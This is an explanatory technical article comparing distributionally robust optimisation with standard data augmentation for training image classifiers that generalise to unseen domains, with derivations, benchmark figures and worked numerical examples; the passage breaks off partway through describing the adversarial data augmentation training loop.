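# Distributionally robust optimisation and standard data augmentation for training on unseen domains

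## The problem of unseen domains and two ways to alter training data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and standard data augmentation are two ways to train a machine-learning model so that it keeps working on data unlike its training data. For example, a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals in white on plain black, sorts new MNIST digits almost without error. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a classifier is right only 27.8% of the time on photographs of house numbers, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

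The house-number collection, SVHN, is one of four test sets in the usual experiment. On the other three, the classifier scores 52.7% for MNIST-M (MNIST digits laid over coloured photographic backgrounds), 39.7% for SYN (computer-generated digits) and 76.9% for USPS (handwritten digits from American mail). The average over all four sets is 49.3%. USPS digits look much like MNIST digits, which probably explains why that score is the highest. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) had already reported the same five figures, so they may well come from one set of runs that later papers have reused. The network is LeNet, a small design from 1998, trained on 10,000 images. Far larger models would do better on house numbers, but researchers keep using LeNet so that their results stay comparable.

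### Training for a domain that supplied no data

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss on the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. This average stands in for the expected loss over the distribution that produced the examples. It is a good stand-in as long as new data come from the same distribution. Nothing in the formula refers to any other distribution, so a model can reach a low loss by relying on facts that hold only in the training set, such as a background that is always black.

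A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scanner. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals whose equipment differs, so that the same kind of cell sample comes out with different staining. Domain generalisation means training a model to work on domains the developer has no data from. It is harder than domain adaptation, in which the developer has at least some data from the new domain, with or without labels (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017, *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*). Sometimes nobody can collect such data in time. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of robots, where every combination of task, machine, surroundings and camera produces its own distribution,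 and the developer learns which combinations matter only after deployment.

In single-source domain generalisation, all the training data come from one domain. Zheng and colleagues mention tight budgets and privacy rules as constraints that can limit a developer to one. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts existing methods into four families: aligning the features of different source domains, meta-learning (holding out some source domains as a rehearsal for unseen ones), data augmentation, and regularisation, which constrains the model itself. Because alignment and meta-learning in their usual forms need at least two source domains, while augmentation needs only one, most single-source work alters the training data.

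DRO chooses the model whose worst average loss over a set of distributions is smallest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that if every unseen domain is a weighted mixture of the training domains, domain generalisation becomes a DRO problem, because those mixtures form the set of distributions. With only one training domain, the only mixture is that domain itself, so the developer has to construct the other distributions by reweighting the training examples or moving them.

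### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Two domains can differ in their inputs, in how inputs relate to labels, or in both. In an input shift, or covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In a label-relation shift, or concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an input shift with a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. One of its examples of a label-relation shift is the revision of the clinical criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, after which the same patient record could carry a different label.

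Label-relation shifts are common in tabular data about people. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of domains in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. Label-relation shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the pairs. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was right 81.7% of the time in California, where it was trained, and 71.4% of the time in Puerto Rico. Adding a column for English-speaking ability raised its accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%. Presumably, people with the same recorded age, schooling and occupation had different chances of earning that much depending on how well they spoke English, which the original table left out.

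Images are less prone to this because, as Liu and colleagues note, people usually label an image by looking at it, so most of what determines the label is in the input. A seven on a house front, for example, is still labelled as a seven. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses the case where two domains have no inputs in common. The usual definition of a label-relation shift then fails, because there is no shared input at which to compare the labels. MNIST and the house-number photographs are close to this case, so the claim that only their inputs differ rests on a judgement that a person would label both kinds of image by the same rule.

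Altering inputs while keeping their labels can address input shift only, because each added example applies the old relation between input and label to a new input. Editing Californian records could not have revealed how income depends on English in Puerto Rico. However, this method can address some input shifts that look like label-relation shifts. Suppose most red shapes in the training set are hearts and the next domain has red squares. The relation between colour and label has changed, but shape still determines the label, so this is an input shift when the input is the whole image. Training on randomly recoloured copies can teach the model to ignore colour.

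Real shifts often change several parts of the distribution at once. Butler and colleagues judge that this is more common than not in healthcare, which limits what any method of altering inputs can guarantee there.

### Random changes and changes that raise the loss

Standard augmentation adds randomly transformed copies of the training examples. Given an MNIST image of a seven, the training program might draw a random angle of 12 degrees, rotate the image by that angle and store the result as another seven. On the next pass it may draw a different angle or change the brightness instead. The developer fixes the list of transformations beforehand, and the random choice does not depend on the model's loss. The transformations must be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. A six can be rotated by 12 degrees, for example, but not by 180, which would make it a nine.

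Worst-case augmentation, which the literature calls adversarial data augmentation, starts from the same seven and the current model. The program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Volpi and colleagues take 15 such steps per image in their digit experiment. A penalty on movement keeps the altered image near the original. If the current model tends to confuse sevens with ones, the altered image will probably get a higher score for "one". The program still labels the image as a seven, and the model trains on it. The procedure approximates a form of DRO whose set contains the distributions near the training data, as measured by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far examples must move to turn one collection into another.

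The contrast is between an average and a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, state it as two ways of measuring a finished classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

The left side is accuracy averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions such as fog or blur, weighted by how often each occurs. The right side is accuracy under the most damaging small change $\delta$ of size less than $b$. Standard augmentation trains for something like the average, with the developer's transformations in place of real corruptions, while worst-case augmentation trains for something like the minimum. Volpi and colleagues allow larger changes than the small ones in the formula, though, because they want a model that withstands a new domain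 as well as imperceptible tampering.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence for comparing these methods comes from four image benchmarks. Digits, the benchmark from the opening example, contains five collections of images of the numerals 0 to 9. Researchers train models on MNIST and test them on SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN and USPS.

Li and colleagues assembled PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images from four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches) and seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). In a common single-source version, researchers train models on the photographs and test them on the other three domains.

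*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a much larger dataset with about 0.6 million images in 345 categories. Researchers usually train models on its real-world photographs and test them on its clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings by players of an online game.

Hendrycks and Dietterich created CIFAR-10-C by corrupting the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Models are meant to be trained on clean images, and the creators discourage training on the test corruptions.

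PACS labels a dog as a dog in every domain, and the other three benchmarks also keep their categories fixed. *Ego4OOD* (2026), which introduces a video benchmark, defends this design by arguing that generalisation is tested most informatively when the inputs shift a lot but their relation to the labels shifts little. With this design, a high score on these benchmarks is evidence only of how well a model handles input shift.

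### Four views of what a developer should do

Volpi and colleagues argue that if the developer cannot know which domain comes next, the safest course is to train against the nearby distribution on which the current model performs worst. The developer must still decide how far to search, and Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that the right distance is unknown in advance. How well this works depends largely on whether the worst distribution within that distance resembles any domain the model will encounter.

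A different view is that diverse random changes are enough. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, and they recommend trying hand-chosen augmentation first, provided that the changes match how real data vary. This condition matters because random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but reduced accuracy on images of cells.

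Zheng and colleagues keep the search but limit it to plausible changes. They object that unrestricted changes to pixels produce images close to the originals, which overlap little with the data of unseen domains. Their method takes 12 standard transformations, such as rotation, and searches for the settings that raise the model's loss. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) presents a variant that learns prompts to steer an image generator towards difficult domains. In both methods, the developer or the generator has to supply a range of changes that includes something like the actual change in domain.

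The most sceptical view is that a developer should rely on neither method unless the likely shift is known. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the data to match the new patients, with little effect, and then discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Liu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from tabular data, where adding a missing column or a small sample from the new domain can help more than changing the algorithm. ERM is also a reasonable default. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes an earlier standardised comparison in which carefully tuned ERM matched or beat prominent domain generalisation methods. Wiles and colleagues disagree in part, since they found gains over ERM from augmentation and from pretraining on other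 images. But they found no way to pick the best method from the dataset alone, and they too urge researchers to focus on cases where something is known about the shift. In the single-source setting, that knowledge must come from something other than target data, such as a hospital's equipment list.

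## How distributionally robust optimisation defines a worst-case distribution

To train a model against the worst distribution near the training data, a developer needs exact meanings for "near" and "worst". Volpi and colleagues start from the general DRO problem:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \sup_{P:\, D(P,P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and $\Theta$ is the set of values they can take. $P_0$ is the training distribution, which in practice gives each of the $n$ training examples a probability of $1/n$. $P$ is a candidate distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and $D(P,P_0)$ measures how far it is from $P_0$. The radius $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed, and the distributions within it form the ambiguity set. $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over examples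 drawn from $P$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The supremum, $\sup$, is the largest value that the average loss reaches or approaches within the set.

The supremum gives the worst distribution for a fixed model, and the minimum is then taken over models. If $\rho = 0$, the set contains only $P_0$ and the problem is ERM. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the opposite extreme for Wasserstein sets. When the radius is at least the greatest distance between any two possible data points, the set includes distributions that put all probability on one point, so the worst case is the worst possible data point.

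Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes many that a long sales record would rule out. In the 2010s researchers therefore began to use balls of tunable size around the observed data. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still presents Wasserstein and f-divergence balls as the canonical examples.

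The radius can serve two purposes. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret it as the largest estimation error the developer wants to guard against. This error arises because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. It shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius can shrink too. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, keep the radius fixed because they want robustness to an actual change between training and use. Domain generalisation needs a fixed radius because, for example, adding a million MNIST digits would not bring the training data any closer to photographs of house numbers.

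### Reweighting the training examples

An f-divergence measures how far one distribution reweights another:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{P(X,Y)}{P_0(X,Y)}\right)\right].$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, unrelated to the model $f$ in the ERM formula. The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. On a training set, the ratio inside the brackets is a weight $r_i$ for each example, and the worst case within the ball is

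$$\sup_{r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i) \le \rho, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i = 1, \quad r_i \ge 0,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. An example with $r_i = 2$ counts twice as much as it does in ERM, and one with $r_i = 0$ drops out.

No distribution in a KL or Pearson ball around the training distribution gives weight to a new example. For both divergences, $f(t)/t$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, so any probability at a point outside the training set makes the divergence infinite. With 10,000 MNIST digits, the KL divergence is greatest when all the weight falls on one digit, where it equals $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. A ball of that radius contains every reweighting of the digits, so a larger radius adds nothing. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016)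 makes the more general objection that such sets leave out too many relevant distributions.

Some f-divergences are less strict. Total variation, with $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}|t-1|$, allows a limited amount of probability on new points, although Kuhn and colleagues note that definitions in the literature often exclude these points. Even when new points are allowed, the divergence does not depend on where they lie. Putting 1% of the probability on slightly tilted sevens gives the same divergence as putting it on random noise.

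The KL case has a simple solution if a penalty replaces the radius. The weights then maximise the average loss minus $1/\beta$ times the divergence, where a larger $\beta$ allows stronger reweighting. With $q_i = r_i/n$ as the probability of example $i$, and $\mu$ as a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ell_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log(n q_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_i = \frac{e^{\beta \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}.$$

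The weight of an example therefore grows exponentially with its loss. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) use these weights as sampling probabilities, so the network trains more often on the examples with the highest loss. This can help with kinds of examples that are rare in the training set, but not with kinds that are missing from it.

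### When reweighting leads back to the ERM classifier

Hu and colleagues found a further problem with f-divergence balls in classification. When the loss is the misclassification rate, each example has a loss of 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The worst-case distribution shifts weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. Because $f$ is convex, giving all misclassified examples the same weight achieves a given shift with the smallest divergence. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it rises with that share.

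Under the Pearson divergence, a classifier with an ordinary error rate $e$ has a worst-case error of $e + \sqrt{\rho\, e(1-e)}$ when the radius $\rho$ is moderate. At $\rho = 0.25$, a classifier that errs on 10% of the examples has a worst-case error of 25%, and one that errs on 20% has a worst-case error of 40%. The two classifiers keep this order at any radius that leaves both worst-case errors below 100%. Within that range, a developer who picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also picks the one with the lowest ordinary error.

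Developers rarely train on the misclassification rate, because it jumps between values and has no useful gradient. They use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for such losses under strong conditions:

- The function $f$ is differentiable.
- The developer knows the true training distribution, as if from unlimited data.
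- The model can represent any function (strictly, any measurable one).
- The loss belongs to a standard family, called classification-calibrated, and treats the classes symmetrically. Logistic loss and cross-entropy both qualify.

Under these conditions, the DRO and ERM classifiers both predict the label that is most probable under the training distribution, for almost every input that has weight in the worst case. To see roughly why, suppose that 70% of the patients with a certain record are healthy. Extra weight on the sick 30% can move the prediction towards an even split. But if the prediction favoured "sick", the healthy patients would have the higher loss and would get the extra weight, which would move the prediction back.

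The result is weaker when the data and the model are limited. For models with a single numerical output, which covers binary classification, Hu and colleagues prove that ERM could converge to any solution that DRO training converges to, if ERM used a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The resulting classifier can differ from the one ERM produces with the original loss, but mainly because it is more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. In their experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5, f-divergence DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. On MNIST, the error rate was 11.5% for DRO and 10.0% for ERM. It follows from the result for misclassification rates that the DRO classifiers also had higher error in the worst case they were trained for.

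The theorem applies only to some uses of DRO. It assumes that the training loss differs from the misclassification rate that the developer cares about, so it does not cover regression with the same loss in training and testing. It also assumes that the weights can vary freely from one example to the next, a freedom that Hu and colleagues propose removing.

### Reweighting known groups

Group DRO gives all the examples in a group the same weight. The developer divides the training data into groups beforehand and solves

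$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{w} \; \sum_{g} p_g\, w_g\, R_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_g f(w_g) \le \rho, \quad \sum_g p_g w_g = 1, \quad w_g \ge 0,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the training data in group $g$, $R_g$ is the average loss in that group, and $w_g$ is its weight. The formula assumes that the mixture of groups may change while the data within each group keep the same distribution. With a large enough radius, all the weight can fall on the group with the highest loss, and the developer minimises the loss of the worst group.

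An example shows why Hu and colleagues' theorem fails here. Two groups each make up half of the data. Classifier A errs on 2% of one group and 18% of the other, which averages 10%. Classifier B errs on 12% of both. ERM selects A, and so does DRO with a ball that reweights individual examples, as the formula above shows. Under a group reweighting with a Pearson radius of 0.25, the group weights can move to 0.5 and 1.5. The worst-case error then rises to 14% for A but stays at 12% for B, so group DRO selects B. Hu and colleagues show that for moderate radii the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the group losses. Group DRO thus gives up some average accuracy to make the groups' error rates more equal.

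The developer has to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subtypes such as strains of flu, or the time and place of data collection. With a single training domain, grouping can still prepare a model for a different mixture of known subtypes. But if every MNIST digit has a black background, no choice of groups produces a coloured background.

### Moving examples to new places

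A Wasserstein ball can contain examples that are not in the training data. Its distance is the least average cost of turning one distribution into the other:

$$D(P,P_0) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,P_0)} \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c\big((X,Y),(X_0,Y_0)\big)\big].$$

The transport plan $M$ is a joint distribution that specifies how much probability moves from each training example $(X_0,Y_0)$ to each destination $(X,Y)$. $\Pi(P,P_0)$ is the set of all plans that start from $P_0$ and end at $P$, and the infimum, $\inf$, takes the lowest cost over these plans. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand, with $c$ as the cost of carrying one unit of sand from one place to another.

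Because cost depends on distance, a small rotation of every seven can be cheap while replacing every seven with noise is expensive. Volpi and colleagues use the cost

$$c\big((z,y),(z',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-z'\|_2^2 + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$ equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The infinite term rules out any change of label. A ball with this cost therefore represents only input shifts, and it also fixes the proportion of each class. If a tenth of the training digits are sevens, then a tenth of the digits in every distribution in the ball are sevens. Reweighting can represent a domain with more sevens, which this ball cannot.

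The infinite term keeps the recorded label fixed, but it does not ensure that the label is still correct. Suppose $z$ is the list of pixel values of a 32-by-32 colour image, each between 0 and 1. Raising all 3,072 values by 0.5, roughly the change from a black background to a mid-grey one, has a cost of 384. Erasing the top stroke of a white seven, perhaps 40 pixels, has a cost of only 60. A budget per image that allows the grey background therefore also allows the seven to become something like a one while still labelled "seven".

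Partly for this reason, Volpi and colleagues measure distance between features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, instead of between pixels. They argue that distances between the features of powerful networks usually correspond to differences in visual meaning. This is less clear for a small network that has seen only white digits on black, since nothing in its training data shows that colour is irrelevant. The features also change during training, so the ambiguity set changes too.

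The three kinds of set can represent different shifts:

| Ambiguity set | What can change | What stays fixed | Example of a shift it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball (KL or Pearson) | The weight of each example | The examples themselves | More older patients, if the training data include some |
| Group DRO | The weight of each known group | The distribution within each group | More patients from one known clinic |
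| Wasserstein ball with an infinite cost for changing labels | The inputs | The proportion of each label | The same digits in new colours, if the radius reaches that far |

The unseen domains in the benchmarks contain new kinds of image, so only the Wasserstein ball naturally suits them. Whether a ball of usable size contains similar images depends on the cost function and the radius.

### From all distributions to one search per example

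The supremum over a Wasserstein ball ranges over infinitely many distributions, and a computer cannot try them all. A dual formulation reduces the problem to a separate search for each training example. The derivation starts by replacing the fixed radius with a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost:

$$\sup_{P} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big] - \gamma D(P,P_0) \Big\}.$$

The next step inserts the definition of $D$. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan is the same as choosing the plan that leaves the most after its cost, so the infimum becomes a supremum:

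$$\sup_{P} \; \sup_{M \in \Pi(P,P_0)} \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y)) - \gamma\, c\big((X,Y),(X_0,Y_0)\big)\Big].$$

A plan determines where all the probability ends up, so there is no need to choose $P$ separately. The only remaining requirement is that the plan starts from the training distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each example.

The destination of one example does not affect the loss or the cost of any other. The best plan therefore sends each example to the input where loss minus cost is highest. Its label stays the same, because changing it would cost an infinite amount. The result is

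$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_i,y_i)), \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \sup_{x}\Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_i)) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y_i),(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

Volpi and colleagues call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate loss. The input that attains the supremum is an altered version of the training example, and training on such inputs is worst-case augmentation.

Exchanging the supremum and the average in this way is always valid with finitely many examples, but requires a technical condition for a general starting distribution. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) call this condition the interchangeability principle and prove, in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that the formula holds if and only if the principle does.

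They also recover the original problem with a fixed radius. Let $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ be the worst average loss within radius $\rho$. Then for every $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_i,y_i))\Big\}.$$

One half of this equation holds because a distribution within the radius has a transport cost of at most $\rho$, so its average loss cannot exceed $\gamma\rho$ plus the largest value of average loss minus $\gamma$ times transport cost. The other half holds because $\mathcal{L}$ is concave. A larger radius allows at least as much loss, but each extra unit of radius adds no more than the unit before. At each radius, the curve of $\mathcal{L}$ against the radius therefore equals the lowest of the straight lines that touch it from above, and $\gamma$ is the slope of such a line. The $\gamma$ that gives the lowest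 bound is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius.

The formula can fail at $\rho = 0$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at the origin. Moving all the data even slightly raises the loss at every point to 1, so the worst-case average loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the radius $\rho$ is positive.

Developers usually fix $\gamma$ and leave $\rho$ implicit. The effective radius is then the average cost of the movements that the search finds. It can change during training even with $\gamma$ fixed, because the loss changes with the model.

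### Why the penalty must exceed the curvature

The search for the worst input weighs the rise in loss against the rise in cost. With a cost of half the squared distance, the search maximises

$$\ell(\theta;(z,y_0)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|z - z_0\|_2^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the original example. The penalty curves downwards at rate $\gamma$ in every direction. Suppose that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma > L$, the whole expression curves downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak, which a computer can find by repeatedly stepping uphill.

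If $\gamma$ is smaller than the curvature of the loss, the loss can grow faster than the penalty. For example, the loss $x^2/2$ has curvature 1, so for any $\gamma$ below 1, the loss minus the penalty increases without limit as $x$ moves away. The supremum is then infinite for every model with that loss, so the developer can't use it to choose between models. Cross-entropy grows more slowly at a distance, roughly in proportion to the features, so its supremum is finite for any positive $\gamma$. But the loss minus the penalty may have several local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at one that is not the highest.

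Volpi and colleagues assume $\gamma > L$ in their theorems. For cross-entropy, their bound on $L$ grows with the weights of the network's final layer, so a penalty large enough early in training may become too small later. Their experiments use values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, and the smallest almost certainly violate the condition. With a penalty that weak, the number and size of the uphill steps limit the movement more than the penalty does. The theorems also assume that every possible list of feature values comes from some input. This is false for the many networks whose last hidden layer outputs no negative numbers.

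### Three points on a line

In a small example, the training data are the unlabelled points 0, 1 and 2, and the loss at a point $x$ is $x^2/2$. The penalty for moving a point from $x$ to $x'$ is $\gamma(x'-x)^2/2$, with $\gamma = 3$. The model stays fixed, so the only task is to find the worst-case distribution.

For each point, the search maximises $\tfrac{1}{2}x'^2 - \tfrac{3}{2}(x'-x)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

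$$x' - 3(x'-x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x' = \tfrac{3}{2}x.$$

The points move to 0, 1.5 and 3. Their losses rise from 0, 0.5 and 2 (mean 0.833) to 0, 1.125 and 4.5 (mean 1.875). The costs are 0, 0.125 and 0.5 (mean 0.208). The point at 0 does not move because the loss is flat there, so a small step gains nothing. The point at 2 moves furthest because the loss is steepest there.

These figures also agree with the formula for a fixed radius. At $\gamma = 3$, the mean robust surrogate loss is $1.875 - 3 \times 0.208 = 1.25$. With $\rho = 0.208$, the sum of $\gamma\rho$ and the mean surrogate loss is smallest at $\gamma = 3$, where it equals $0.625 + 1.25 = 1.875$. The moved points are therefore the worst distribution within a radius of 0.208.

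For a general $\gamma$ above 1, each point moves to $\gamma x/(\gamma - 1)$. A lower penalty moves the points much further:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | New points | Mean loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 1.11, 2.22 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0, 1.5, 3 | 1.875 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0, 3, 6 | 7.5 | 3.33 |

Exponential reweighting leaves the points at 0, 1 and 2 and changes only their weights. With weights proportional to $e$ to the power of the loss, the points receive 1, 1.65 and 7.39, which after division by their sum become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The mean loss rises to about 1.55. Comparing this with 1.875 does not show which method is harsher, because a KL divergence and a transport cost have different units. The important difference is that reweighting, however strong, can never raise the mean loss above 2, the highest loss in the training data, whereas moving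 the points can once the penalty is low enough.

The example also shows a limitation of the Wasserstein worst case. The points move right because the loss rises in that direction. If the next domain consisted of points near −5, no penalty above 1 would place a training point there.

### Small shifts as a penalty on the gradient

When $\gamma$ is large, the worst-case input stays close to the original, and the search has an approximate solution. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $z_0$ and $d = z - z_0$ for the movement. Near $z_0$ the loss is approximately $\ell(z_0) + g^\top d$, so the search becomes

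$$\sup_d \Big\{\ell(z_0) + g^\top d - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

The derivative with respect to $d$ is $g - \gamma d$, which is zero at $d = g/\gamma$. Each example thus moves in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, by a distance proportional to the slope. At this point the loss has gained $\|g\|_2^2/\gamma$, and the penalty takes back half of the gain:

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \ell(z_0) + \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\gamma} - \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2\gamma} = \ell(z_0) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|g\|_2^2.$$

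DRO with a large penalty is therefore close to ERM with an added term that grows with the steepness of the loss. It favours models whose loss changes little when a training example moves slightly.

Volpi and colleagues print the factor as $1/\gamma$ in their main text, twice the correct value for their own cost function. The calculation in their appendix gives the right bounds,

$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2(\gamma+L)} \;\le\; \phi_\gamma - \ell(z_0) \;\le\; \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2(\gamma-L)},$$

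but the statements of their results leave out the 2. The three-point example confirms the smaller factor. At $\gamma = 30$, the robust surrogate loss exceeds the ordinary mean loss by 0.0287. The factor $1/(2\gamma)$ predicts 0.0278, and $1/\gamma$ predicts 0.0556. The slip has little practical effect, since developers choose $\gamma$ by trial anyway, but it matters to anyone who wants to convert a penalty into a radius.

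A theorem in the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues provides an independent check. It concerns the textbook Wasserstein distance, which for squared distances is the square root of the average squared movement. For smooth losses and a small radius $r$ in these units, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\text{mean loss} + r\sqrt{\text{mean of } \|g\|_2^2}.$$

Volpi and colleagues use half the squared distance as the cost and do not take a square root, so $\rho = r^2/2$. Minimising $\gamma\rho + G/(2\gamma)$ over $\gamma$, where $G$ is the mean of $\|g\|_2^2$, gives $\sqrt{2\rho G} = r\sqrt{G}$, which matches the theorem. Using $G/\gamma$ instead of $G/(2\gamma)$ would make the result too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

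The approximation holds only for small movements. In the three-point example at $\gamma = 3$, it gives an increase of 0.278 in the robust surrogate loss, while the true increase is 0.417. Volpi and colleagues derive a more accurate formula for the movement by including the curvature of the loss, and this formula gives the new points exactly for the quadratic loss in the example. But it also relies on an expansion around the original example, and a photograph of a house number is far from an MNIST digit. Treating DRO as a gradient penalty therefore explains how the method behaves near the training data, but by itself gives little reason to expect better accuracy in a distant domain.

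For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the features has a simple form. The final layer holds one list of weights, $\theta_{c,j}$, for each class $j$, and the model gives that class a probability $p_j$. The squared gradient is

$$\|g\|_2^2 = \Big\|\theta_{c,y} - \sum_j p_j\, \theta_{c,j}\Big\|_2^2,$$

the squared distance between the weights of the correct class and the average weights of all classes, with each class counted according to its predicted probability. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation, pulls all weights towards zero. This penalty instead pulls the average towards the weights of the correct class, and it vanishes when the model gives that class a probability of 1. An MNIST seven that the model already classifies with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty and, when $\gamma$ is large, hardly moves. Most of the movement comes from digits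 about which the model is still unsure.

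## Turning the worst case into new training examples

The argument for worst-case augmentation is that a model with a low average loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data has a loss at least as low on every other distribution within that distance. Developers therefore do not have to guess which distribution the model will encounter. Volpi and colleagues have in mind systems such as self-driving cars, which may encounter cities and weather that developers did not anticipate.

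Zheng and colleagues add a practical reason to search for images with a high loss. Data from unseen domains usually have a high average loss under the current model, so the search might find images that resemble them. This reasoning is suggestive at best, because many images that belong to no real domain, such as random noise, can also have a high loss.

Volpi and colleagues also compare their approach with domain randomisation, in which a simulator renders the same scene in many random styles in the hope that the real world will look like one of them. Their method has the same aim but needs no simulator, because it computes new images from existing ones.

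### The training loop

Their method is ADA, short for adversarial data augmentation (some later papers use the name GUD). It has four steps:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps.
2. Draw $n$ images from the dataset. With the network's parameters frozen, move each image uphill on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance from its starting point.
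3. Add the altered images to the dataset, each with the label of the image it came from.
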